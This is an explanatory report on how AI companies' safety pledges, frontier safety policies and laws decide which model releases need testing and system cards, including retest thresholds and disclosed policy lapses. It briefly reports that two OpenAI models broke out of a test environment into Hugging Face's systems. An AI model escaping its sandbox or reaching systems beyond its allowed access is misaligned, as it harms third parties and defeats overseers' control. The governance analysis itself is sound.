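# How AI companies decide that a model release falls outside their safety pledges

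## What AI companies have promised, and how a release comes under a promise

Companies that build the most advanced AI models have promised governments and the public that they will test those models for dangerous abilities and publish a safety report when they release them. Each promise covers only some models and releases, and the company that made it usually decides which. In April 2025, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released a family of models called GPT-4.1 without the kind of safety report that had accompanied earlier models. OpenAI said that no report was due because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Whether that was a fair reading of its promises depends on what they cover.

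A frontier model is, roughly, a model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, though the exact cutoff varies by document. Each pledge, policy or law sets its cutoff in its coverage clause, the part that specifies which models and releases it applies to.

### System cards and the tests behind them

The safety report is usually called a system card or model card, and system cards are generally longer. It describes what a model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has seventy pages before its chapter on the most dangerous capabilities. Those pages cover training data, use of the model inside OpenAI, refusals of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around those refusals), health advice, false statements and deceptive behavior. They also include tests by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security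 Institute and Apollo Research.

Not every release gets a document of that size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, covers an update to two existing models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A promise to publish "a report" could therefore mean several things. Under the pledge that companies made to the White House in 2023, which OpenAI reproduces on its website, the company decides a report's length and depth, but the report should include the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

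The tests that attract the most attention are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm or could do it unaided. The usual subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research nonprofit that itself tests AI models. Testers can ask the model difficult biology questions and compare its answers with those of experts. They can also run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. Anthropic ran uplift trials on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model and also tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

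A low score on such a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. A model may do badly because it refused to answer or lacked the right tools, and a determined user might get past the refusal or supply the tools. Seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities.

### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a set of rules that a company publishes for testing its advanced models and adding protections when the models become dangerous. In it, the company decides beforehand what a bad test result is and what to do about it, because otherwise the result would have no consequences. METR introduced the idea in 2023.

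In outline, the company tests the model and compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability written down in advance. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The company then releases the model, or holds it back if the safeguards are not good enough.

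OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main thresholds. A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. It is "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

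In July 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the launch of ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser and other tools for the user, as High in biology and chemistry, and was activating the matching safeguards. OpenAI took longer to classify its Astra model. It first thought that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and concluded that it did after more evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at that level, and the company required stronger safeguards for its release.

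In both cases the company judged its own model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the company's test results, according to the system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). The thresholds also leave a good deal to judgment, since reasonable people can disagree about when help becomes "meaningful." METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia.

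*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies and found a median score of about 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would reach 54 percent. The scores depend heavily on the criteria used. The paper also found that vague commitments make it hard for an outsider to determine whether a company has kept them, a finding more useful than the scores for questions of coverage.

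### Who promised what, and who can enforce it

Company policies are one of several kinds of safety promise. In July 2023 seven companies agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments, including testing and public reporting, and nine more companies joined later. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy that September. A month later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described how British officials had encouraged other companies to publish theirs before an international summit on AI safety.

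At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies turned that request into a pledge. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024) committed them to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the following summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four companies have joined since. The dates for the White House pledge in the table below come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

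| Pledge | Joined | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
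| Seoul | Later | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

The lists of signatories overlap only partly, so the same conduct can break one company's promise but not another's. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed at Seoul but not at the White House, so a complaint about a Grok release has to rest on the Seoul text, xAI's own policy or a law.

Nobody can enforce either pledge. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties, and that the White House commitments included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. The researchers scored the sixteen signatories on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 54 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

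The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check, although the number of companies that kept it depends on what counts as a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to publish one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six and describes the other two separately. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

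A company's own policy binds it only until the company changes it. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them issued between February and May 2026. Companies have a legitimate reason to revise their policies, since the field moves so fast that a policy nobody updated would soon be useless. But anyone who accuses a company of breaking its policy has to check which version was in force on the day of the release.

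Laws are the newest source of obligations and the only one with penalties. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order changes. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

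California adopted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York enacted a similar law that December, as IAPP's *The new frontier* records. Illinois followed in mid-2026 and added a requirement for yearly outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that ignores its own rules may now be breaking the law. But the company still writes those rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes much of the statute as a codification of what major companies already claimed to do.

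Legal force also does not help when the law doesn't cover what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident.

### The four parts of a coverage clause

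Pledges, policies and laws differ a great deal in style, but a coverage clause in any of them has to settle the same four matters: which model, which event, what the company owes and by when, and who decides doubtful cases. Take an invented example:

> We will publish a system card for each new frontier model by the day of its general release. Our safety committee decides which models are frontier models.

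The promise applies to "each new frontier model," and both "new" and "frontier" are open to argument. A company might retrain an existing model on fresh data, or sell a smaller and cheaper version of it, and deny that the result is new. "Frontier" implies a comparison but doesn't specify whether it is with the company's own earlier models or with everyone's, or whether it covers all tasks or only some. Some rules rely instead on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

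The event that triggers the invented clause is "general release." Before then, a company trains the model, often has its own staff use it, and may offer it to customers as a preview or an experiment. The company has no obligations under the clause during these stages, even if a preview lasts for months and anyone can sign up. Real documents vary in which stages they cover. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate," before and during training. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the company's internal use of its models.

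The model and the event together make up the trigger, the fact that brings the duty into force. The company must provide "a system card," and the deadline is "by the day of" release. The clause doesn't specify what the card must contain, so a two-page card would satisfy it. Without the deadline, a card that arrived three months after launch would satisfy it too. The White House commitments list the contents of a report but set no date for it.

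The last part is the decision, which the example gives to "our safety committee." Deleting that sentence would change little, because the company would still decide whether to publish a card. Reading the promise broadly would also take up the company's staff time and perhaps delay its launch. The alternative is to let an outsider decide, such as a regulator with the power to examine the model.

A promise that is strict on one of these points can still be avoided if it is loose on another. The deadline in the example is firm, but a company could escape it by calling the launch a preview.

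### Four different complaints

When critics accuse a company of breaking its safety promises over a release, they may mean that it published no report, published one late, published a thin one, or failed to apply a safeguard. People often fail to distinguish these complaints, but a good answer to one may not address another.

If there is no report, the dispute is over whether the promise applied to the release. The company can reply that the promise never covered the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. A missing report also does not prove that the company skipped the tests. Wang and colleagues note this limit in their own scores, since a company may have kept a commitment without publishing any evidence of it.

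A company that publishes a report late has usually accepted that it owed one. Only the dates are then in question, and they are easy to establish unless the company and its critics disagree about which event the deadline is counted from. A late report does some harm even if it is good, because people have been using the model before they could read it.

It is harder to judge whether a report is detailed enough. Wang and colleagues break the White House reporting commitment into seven yes-or-no items, including capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and adversarial testing, which at least shows what a report has left out. Length alone is a poor guide, because a short addendum can be adequate if the full card it refers to describes a very similar model.

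A complaint that a model lacked a required safeguard usually arises under the company's frontier safety policy. The complaint is valid if the model reached a threshold and the company did not then do what its policy required, even if the company published a long system card on time. Most of the evidence is held by the company, and outsiders see it mainly through the system card, so when a company publishes little about a model, it is hard for anyone to show that the model needed a safeguard it did not get.

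## The White House and Seoul pledges: models beyond the current frontier

The White House and Seoul pledges cover only the most powerful models, but the definition of those models changed twice between July 2023 and May 2024. These small changes in wording matter because, depending on how one reads "current," a company could owe a safety report for nearly every major model it has released since 2023 or for almost none.

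### Three definitions of the frontier

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 limited their promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." The text on OpenAI's website lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one would have to beat. The comparison is with the whole industry, so a Google model that beat all of Google's earlier models but not GPT-4 would have fallen outside the pledge.

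Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and by then the coverage clause had changed. The new version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers models that outperform the signatory's own "current most advanced model." The clause probably changed because few of the new signatories, which included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, were trying to outdo GPT-4, so the July wording would have required almost nothing of them. The September text doesn't extend the new wording to the first seven companies, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a change to the commitments in general.

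The Seoul signatories adopted a different definition in May 2024. In the copy that AGORA archived, frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models." A new model therefore qualifies if it only equals the most advanced ones, whereas the July clause requires it to be better. Because the Seoul definition includes "systems," it also covers products that combine an existing model with new tools. However, it leaves out narrow AI. An image generator could fall under the July clause, which uses DALL-E 2 as a point of comparison, but it would be hard to classify as general-purpose.

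The Seoul definition applies to every mention of models or systems in that pledge. The July clause applies only "where commitments mention particular models." Five of the eight commitments do so: those on adversarial testing, the security of model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, watermarks for AI-generated images and audio, and public reports. The clause does not limit the promises to share information about risks, to study harms to society and to apply AI to problems such as climate change.

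The White House reporting promise also covers only "all new significant model public releases within scope," and neither the July nor the September text defines "significant." A company can therefore accept that its model beats the frontier and still argue that the release wasn't significant enough to need a report. The Seoul promise to report on capabilities and limitations doesn't use the word, but a separate paragraph on transparency lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

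In the White House fact sheet of July 2023, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release" and reporting publicly on what those systems can do. The restriction to models beyond the current frontier was not in the fact sheet but in an accompanying document, so many people probably thought the commitments were broader than they were.

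### Two readings of "current"

None of the White House texts gives a date for "current." It could mean the day the companies signed (the signing-date reading). The July clause would then always compare new models with GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the pledge would cover almost every flagship model since. "Current" could also mean the day a company releases the model in question (the release-day reading). The standard would then rise with every new record, and the clause would cover only the models that set one. The Seoul definition of frontier AI uses the phrase "the most advanced models," which raises the same question.

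In July 2023 both readings gave the same answer, so the earliest commentators did not have to choose between them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in a client note, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), that the pledge would apply only to the next generation of models, those more powerful than anything then on the market. This slightly favors the signing-date reading. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly warned in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the pledge would not cover any system at or below the level of GPT-4, and probably not narrower systems either.

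Other early accounts did not specify when to measure the frontier. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organization GovAI, treated the July clause as a definition of frontier models. A second law firm's note, Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), repeated the Seoul definition without adding a date.

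Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and critics argued that the company's pledges covered the model because of how it ranked against others at release. *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, called the model "clearly in scope" because Google had advertised it as state-of-the-art on many benchmarks. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, from the campaign group PauseAI, described it as arguably the most capable model that any company had released at that point.

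Nolan and Kahn (2025), in the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the pledge as covering models beyond "the current state of the art at the time," which could mean the time of the release or the time of the signing. They thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope.

The critics who relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank tried to prove more than they needed to. If "current frontier" means the frontier when the pledge was signed, they only had to show that the model was better than the GPT-4 of July 2023, which hardly anyone would dispute. By arguing that it led the field in March 2025, they used a reading under which a company whose model ranks second has no obligations.

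The list of examples favors reading "current" as of the signing date. A company can compare a new model with GPT-4 and Claude 2, and it would be odd to name particular models if the standard was going to change within months. But "e.g." introduces the list, so those models may only illustrate the frontier as it stood that summer. "Current" in a standing rule also usually refers to the time when the rule is applied. For example, a club rule that the current president signs the checks applies to whoever is president when a check is signed.

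The word "significant" is some evidence that the pledge measures the frontier as of the signing date. If the pledge covers only models that beat everything else on the market, it is hard to think of a covered release that would be insignificant, so the word is close to redundant. If the frontier is fixed at the signing date, the word spares companies from writing reports on the many minor models that are better than GPT-4 was.

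The promise to protect the weights of unreleased models "in scope" also fits the release-day reading badly, because an unreleased model has no release day. Comparing the model instead with whatever is on the market at any given moment would end a company's duty to guard the weights whenever a competitor released something stronger, which can't be what anyone intended.

Fixing the frontier at the signing date also causes a problem, because even a small, cheap model can now outperform the GPT-4 of 2023. The definition would then cover nearly every new model and do little to distinguish frontier models from the rest. The pledge's wording seems to fit the signing date somewhat better, but its purpose fits the release day. A company could hold either view in good faith, and nobody has the authority to rule that it chose wrongly.

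OpenAI's practice doesn't resolve the question. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, lists the system cards OpenAI had released since signing the voluntary commitments. They covered DALL-E 3, GPT-4's vision capabilities, GPT-4o, o1, the video generator Sora and the web-browsing agent Operator. Some of these are hard to describe as more powerful overall than anything else in the industry. GPT-4's vision capabilities, for instance, were an addition to a model that the July text lists as part of the existing frontier. OpenAI therefore seems to have reported on more than the release-day reading required, but it may simply have thought the cards worth publishing. It described them as cards for "new frontier AI systems," and two months later it said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

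### A worked example

Suppose a single score measured how powerful a model is. The industry's best score was 100 in 2023, was still 100 when companies signed the Seoul pledge, and is 140 today. One company's best score was 90 in 2023 and is 120 today, and the company is about to release a new model. The table shows whether each clause covers the new model if it scores 110, 130 or 140.

| Clause | Date of comparison | Score needed | 110 | 130 | 140 |
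|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Signing | More than 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| July 2023 | Release | More than 140 | No | No | No |
| September 2023 | Signing | More than 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| September 2023 | Release | More than 120 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul 2024 | Signing | At least 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul 2024 | Release | At least 140 | No | No | Yes |

Every clause covers every model if the models are compared with the frontier on the day of signing, but if they are compared with the frontier on the day of release, the set of answers about which models are covered is different for each clause.

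A model that scores 140 ties for the best in the world. The Seoul definition covers it, but on the release-day reading the July clause does not, because the model only equals the frontier. A model that scores 130 is the company's best by a clear margin but ten points behind the leader, so only the September clause covers it. A company that always stayed a little behind the leader could release models for years without the July clause covering any of them, even as they became far more capable than the ones that prompted the pledge in 2023.

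The September clause has a different gap. Suppose the industry leader, whose best model scores 140, also releases one that scores 130, perhaps as a cheaper option for businesses. Under the release-day reading, the leader does not have to report on the second model, but its competitor has to report on one that is equally capable and may be just as dangerous.

Real models do not have a single score. A model may lead in programming and trail in biology. The White House texts use the word "overall" but give no method for combining such results, which leaves more room for argument. Critics of Google got around the problem by quoting Google's own marketing, but a company that wanted to avoid the pledge could advertise more modestly.

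The Seoul definition refers to "the most advanced models" in the plural. If the second-best existing model scores 128, a new model that scores 130 might therefore fall within the definition, even if the best one scores higher. The signatories also agreed to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, which means a company has to predict whether the model will reach the frontier.

### Whether the White House pledge is still in force

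In the July and September texts, the companies say they intend the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." The Seoul pledge has no such clause. Its signatories said their approaches might change and agreed to explain any changes publicly.

When the White House announced the July pledge, it was preparing an executive order and planning to pursue legislation in Congress, so the drafters probably had federal rules in mind. But the wording does not exclude state or foreign rules. A company could argue that the European Union's AI Act or California's SB 53, both already in effect, has ended the pledge.

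How strong that argument is for SB 53 depends on whether the commitments lapse together or separately. The California law covers safety frameworks and public reporting, while the White House pledge also covers watermarks, rewards for finding flaws, and research on bias, so the law looks inadequate as a replacement for the whole pledge. But if each promise can lapse separately, a law on safety reports might be enough to end the promise to publish them. The word "intend" also makes it harder to accuse a company of breaking its word if it leaves the pledge early.

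The administration that took office in 2025 rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

Companies have been vague about whether they still consider themselves bound. In March 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). OpenAI's February 2025 update expresses support for the pledges made at international summits. But the update lists system cards going back to 2023, before the Seoul summit, and describes their contents using phrases from the White House text, so OpenAI was apparently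 still counting them toward the White House pledge.

Google has defended its record without saying which models it thinks the pledges cover. In the spring of 2025, it told Fortune that any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate." By August, its AI division had said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul pledge, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

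The evidence from 2026 is thinner. Anthropic has a web page, updated in July 2026, that matches its practices to the voluntary commitments they serve. The entries on risk assessment and public reporting cite the Seoul pledge and the G7's voluntary code of conduct, but not the White House pledge. Wang and colleagues praised an earlier version of the page in 2025 for helping to clarify overlapping promises, and they named the White House commitments among them. The omission does not show that Anthropic has withdrawn from the White House pledge, and the company may just regard the newer commitments as more relevant.

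The same page describes Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 separately from its voluntary safety policy, which suggests that the company doesn't think a law automatically replaces a promise. The page also says that Anthropic publishes a card or an addendum "with each new model family release." This is another trigger for reports, and it doesn't mention the frontier.

The White House pledge carries no penalties of its own, but whether it is still in force could have legal consequences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices and has previously found that breaking a public promise may count as deceptive. A company facing such a complaint could reply that the pledge had lapsed or had never covered the model.

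### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the pledge. One indicator is whether the company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. A company received a point if something it had published showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest until it reached a decision.

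The scores had a median of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 19.5 points. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing business practices fit the commitments better. That seems plausible, since some of the later signatories mostly do not develop models and had few weights to protect.

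Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The paper reports two averages for it, 17 percent and 22.9 percent, because it lists Palantir's score as zero in one part and full marks in another. Rewards for reporting flaws had the next-lowest average, 34.4 percent, and adversarial testing was barely higher. Watermarking had the highest average, 92.2 percent, partly because companies that make no images or audio got the points automatically.

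The average score for public reporting was 64 percent. All sixteen companies had published information about what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations.

Some low scores may reflect secrecy more than neglect, since a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it guards its weights. The researchers also had to interpret vague promises. Meta, for instance, claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company kept them.

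The study is less informative about which models the pledges cover. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked only at each company's flagship at the end of 2024. They reasoned that the September clause refers to a company's most advanced model and that the July clause lists several flagships, but acknowledged that the pledge may cover other models too. This was a sensible way to keep the work manageable, but a company with a thorough report on its flagship could get full marks for reporting even if it had released five other covered models without one. The scores also include flagships that trailed the industry leader, and on the release-day reading of the July clause, companies owed no reports for those models.

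## Anthropic, Google and OpenAI: rules for when a model must be tested again

The White House and Seoul pledges compare a new model with a frontier that the signatories never defined. Under their own safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were at first supposed to test a model again once it had improved by a set factor since its last dangerous-capability tests. Each company chose its own factor, and all three have since dropped theirs.

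A company needs a retest rule because a model keeps changing after its first tests. The company may continue training it, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), give it new tools, or build a new version on top of it. Good tests are slow, so companies don't want to repeat all of them after every change. The retest rule determines which changes are big enough to require new tests, and therefore which later versions the policy covers in practice.

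### The original figures

Anthropic (2023) set the first numerical threshold for retesting in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. The company promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute," including during training. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a technique that gets twice as much out of each operation doubles effective compute even if the number of operations stays the same. The company also promised to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

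OpenAI set the strictest figure. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published as a beta in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) committed to running its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The mention of breakthroughs fits the reason OpenAI (2023) had given two months earlier for not calling its document a scaling policy, which was that capabilities can rise dramatically without much more scale, for example because of better algorithms.

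Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, had the loosest figure. Google was "aiming to" evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. "Aiming to" is weaker than Anthropic's "will," and "three months of fine-tuning progress" could mean three calendar months or a certain amount of progress.

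A retest interval is safe only if a model that passes today's tests can't become dangerous before the next ones. Anthropic therefore tried to design tests that would raise the alarm when a model was at one-sixth of the dangerous level. Suppose the dangerous level is 600 units of effective compute and the alarm goes off at 100. A model at 99 passes, and its next test is due at 396, four times as much. That is well past the alarm but still short of 600, so the company has some room for error.

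Google also wanted its alarm to trigger by the time a model was within a factor of six of the dangerous level. But the interval between its tests was sixfold too, so the model at 99 would not be due for another test until 594. If the estimate was even slightly off, the model could pass the dangerous level before anyone tested it again, unless the three-month rule required a test first.

### How a company estimates effective compute

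A company can count the operations in a training run, but it has to estimate how much its methods have improved. Anthropic proposed estimating this by tracking performance, such as a model's loss on a test set, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

The effective compute of a model trained with better methods is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to reach the same loss. To estimate it, the company trains several models with the older method, using different amounts of compute. Loss usually falls in a regular way as compute rises, so the company can draw a curve through the results. It then measures the new model's loss and finds the matching amount of compute on the curve.

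A small difference in measured loss can decide whether a model must be tested again. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Quadrupling compute then lowers loss by only 6.7 percent. If the new model's loss is 7 percent lower than the old one's, effective compute has risen about 4.3 times, and a rule with a fourfold threshold requires new tests. If it is 6 percent lower, effective compute has risen about 3.4 times, and no tests are required. Using a different test text could easily change the result by that much.

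Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) tied the measure more closely to the dangers. The company planned to use a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. This is an improvement, since a model's ability to predict restaurant reviews is weak evidence of whether it could help someone make biological weapons. But the choice of datasets and weights could determine whether a model that has improved a lot at coding and hardly at all at science must be tested again. Anthropic called the method an open research question and reserved the right to switch to another metric.

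A shortcut is to multiply the increase in raw compute by the estimated gain from better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this in a footnote about the pace of AI progress, where three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup."

Suppose a company trains a new model with 1.5 times the raw compute of the last one it tested, and must test again when effective compute has risen fourfold. If its researchers estimate that their algorithms have become 3 times as efficient, effective compute has risen 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times, and the company must run new tests. If they estimate 2.5 times, the increase is 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times, and no tests are required. Two competent researchers could easily disagree by that much, and the lower estimate would save the company weeks of work. With either estimate, OpenAI's twofold rule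 would require tests and Google's sixfold rule would not.

The figures looked objective and did narrow the argument to a question with a numerical answer, but the company still supplied that answer. An outsider would have trouble checking it, because the company holds the training records and the results of the smaller runs used to draw the curve.

The 2024 definition also compared models as they were after pretraining, the long first stage of training, so it left out gains from fine-tuning and from better prompts and tools. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no metric for those gains and measured them by the amount of time that had passed instead.

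### How long a company could wait

When a rule requires a new test at a set multiple of effective compute, the time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches a multiple of *k* after 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months. The table assumes algorithms improve sixfold a year. In one column raw compute stays flat, and in the other it doubles each year, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

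| Rule | Months until tests are due, raw compute flat | Months until tests are due, raw compute doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Sixfold (Google) | 12 | 8.7 |

If compute stays flat, a twofold rule requires new tests after about five months, a fourfold rule after about nine months and a sixfold rule after a year. A company with only a sixfold rule could release several improved versions during that year without testing any of them.

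Anthropic's three-month interval would have triggered a new test first in every one of these cases. Effective compute would have to grow 256-fold a year for steady progress to produce a fourfold rise within three months, so the fourfold rule mattered mainly for sudden jumps, such as the training of a much larger model. A fixed interval also requires no estimates. But it ignores how much a model has changed, so a company may have to retest a model that has hardly improved, or may not have to test a far stronger one until the next scheduled date.

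### Anthropic's lapses and the longer interval

When Anthropic replaced version 1.0 in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had run out.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, without first updating the policy. Anthropic thought the text was ambiguous about whether it had to.
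- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area of risk, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was the only one that breached the testing interval itself, and it was probably the least important. The company said its teams had used the time to improve the tests, and outsiders would be right to prefer a good test three days late to a poor one on time.

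The missing buffer is more serious, because it was supposed to make the fourfold interval safe. Anthropic had promised this safety margin, but explained that its techniques couldn't predict the buffer confidently, so the company had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

The weak testing techniques also drew criticism. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed Anthropic's claim that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied in the comments that there had in fact been "significant under-elicitation." But the models were so far from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have shown them crossing.

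Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing these lapses publicly, since version 1.0 required regular reports on deficiencies only to the board. The lapses were also identifiable because the policy was specific, whereas a three-day delay would not break a promise to test "regularly".

Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold figure but extended the interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. That is plausible, given that one of the lapses was a set of tests run without basic techniques. But the interval was mainly what triggered new tests for gradual improvements, so doubling it loosened the rule considerably.

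Version 2.0 also divided testing into two stages. Anthropic would "routinely" make a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model met that standard if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. If a model did not meet the standard, Anthropic's position was that "no further testing is necessary," but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment. The officer also made judgment calls on what the policy meant.

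Comparing each model with the last one that had a full assessment was a sensible choice. Suppose a company releases five versions, each with 1.4 times the effective compute of the one before. If the company compared each version only with its predecessor, none would reach the factor of four. But the fifth has about 5.4 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, so the rule applies.

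The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected to the word "routinely" because Anthropic had not said how often it would make the preliminary assessment. It argued that Anthropic should instead have committed to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The Anthropic employee replied that they didn't understand the objection. It has some merit, because a company that doesn't check until the eighth month won't notice until then that six months have passed. But the policy also stated that testing should "ideally" finish within about a month of when a model reaches the standard, not of when the company checks. The wording therefore left a fairly small gap, and the longer interval was the bigger concession.

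### What replaced the figures

Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule in version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public on a given date, plus some it uses only internally, and includes evaluations of their capabilities. The policy still sets a schedule, but for publishing reports rather than for testing models.

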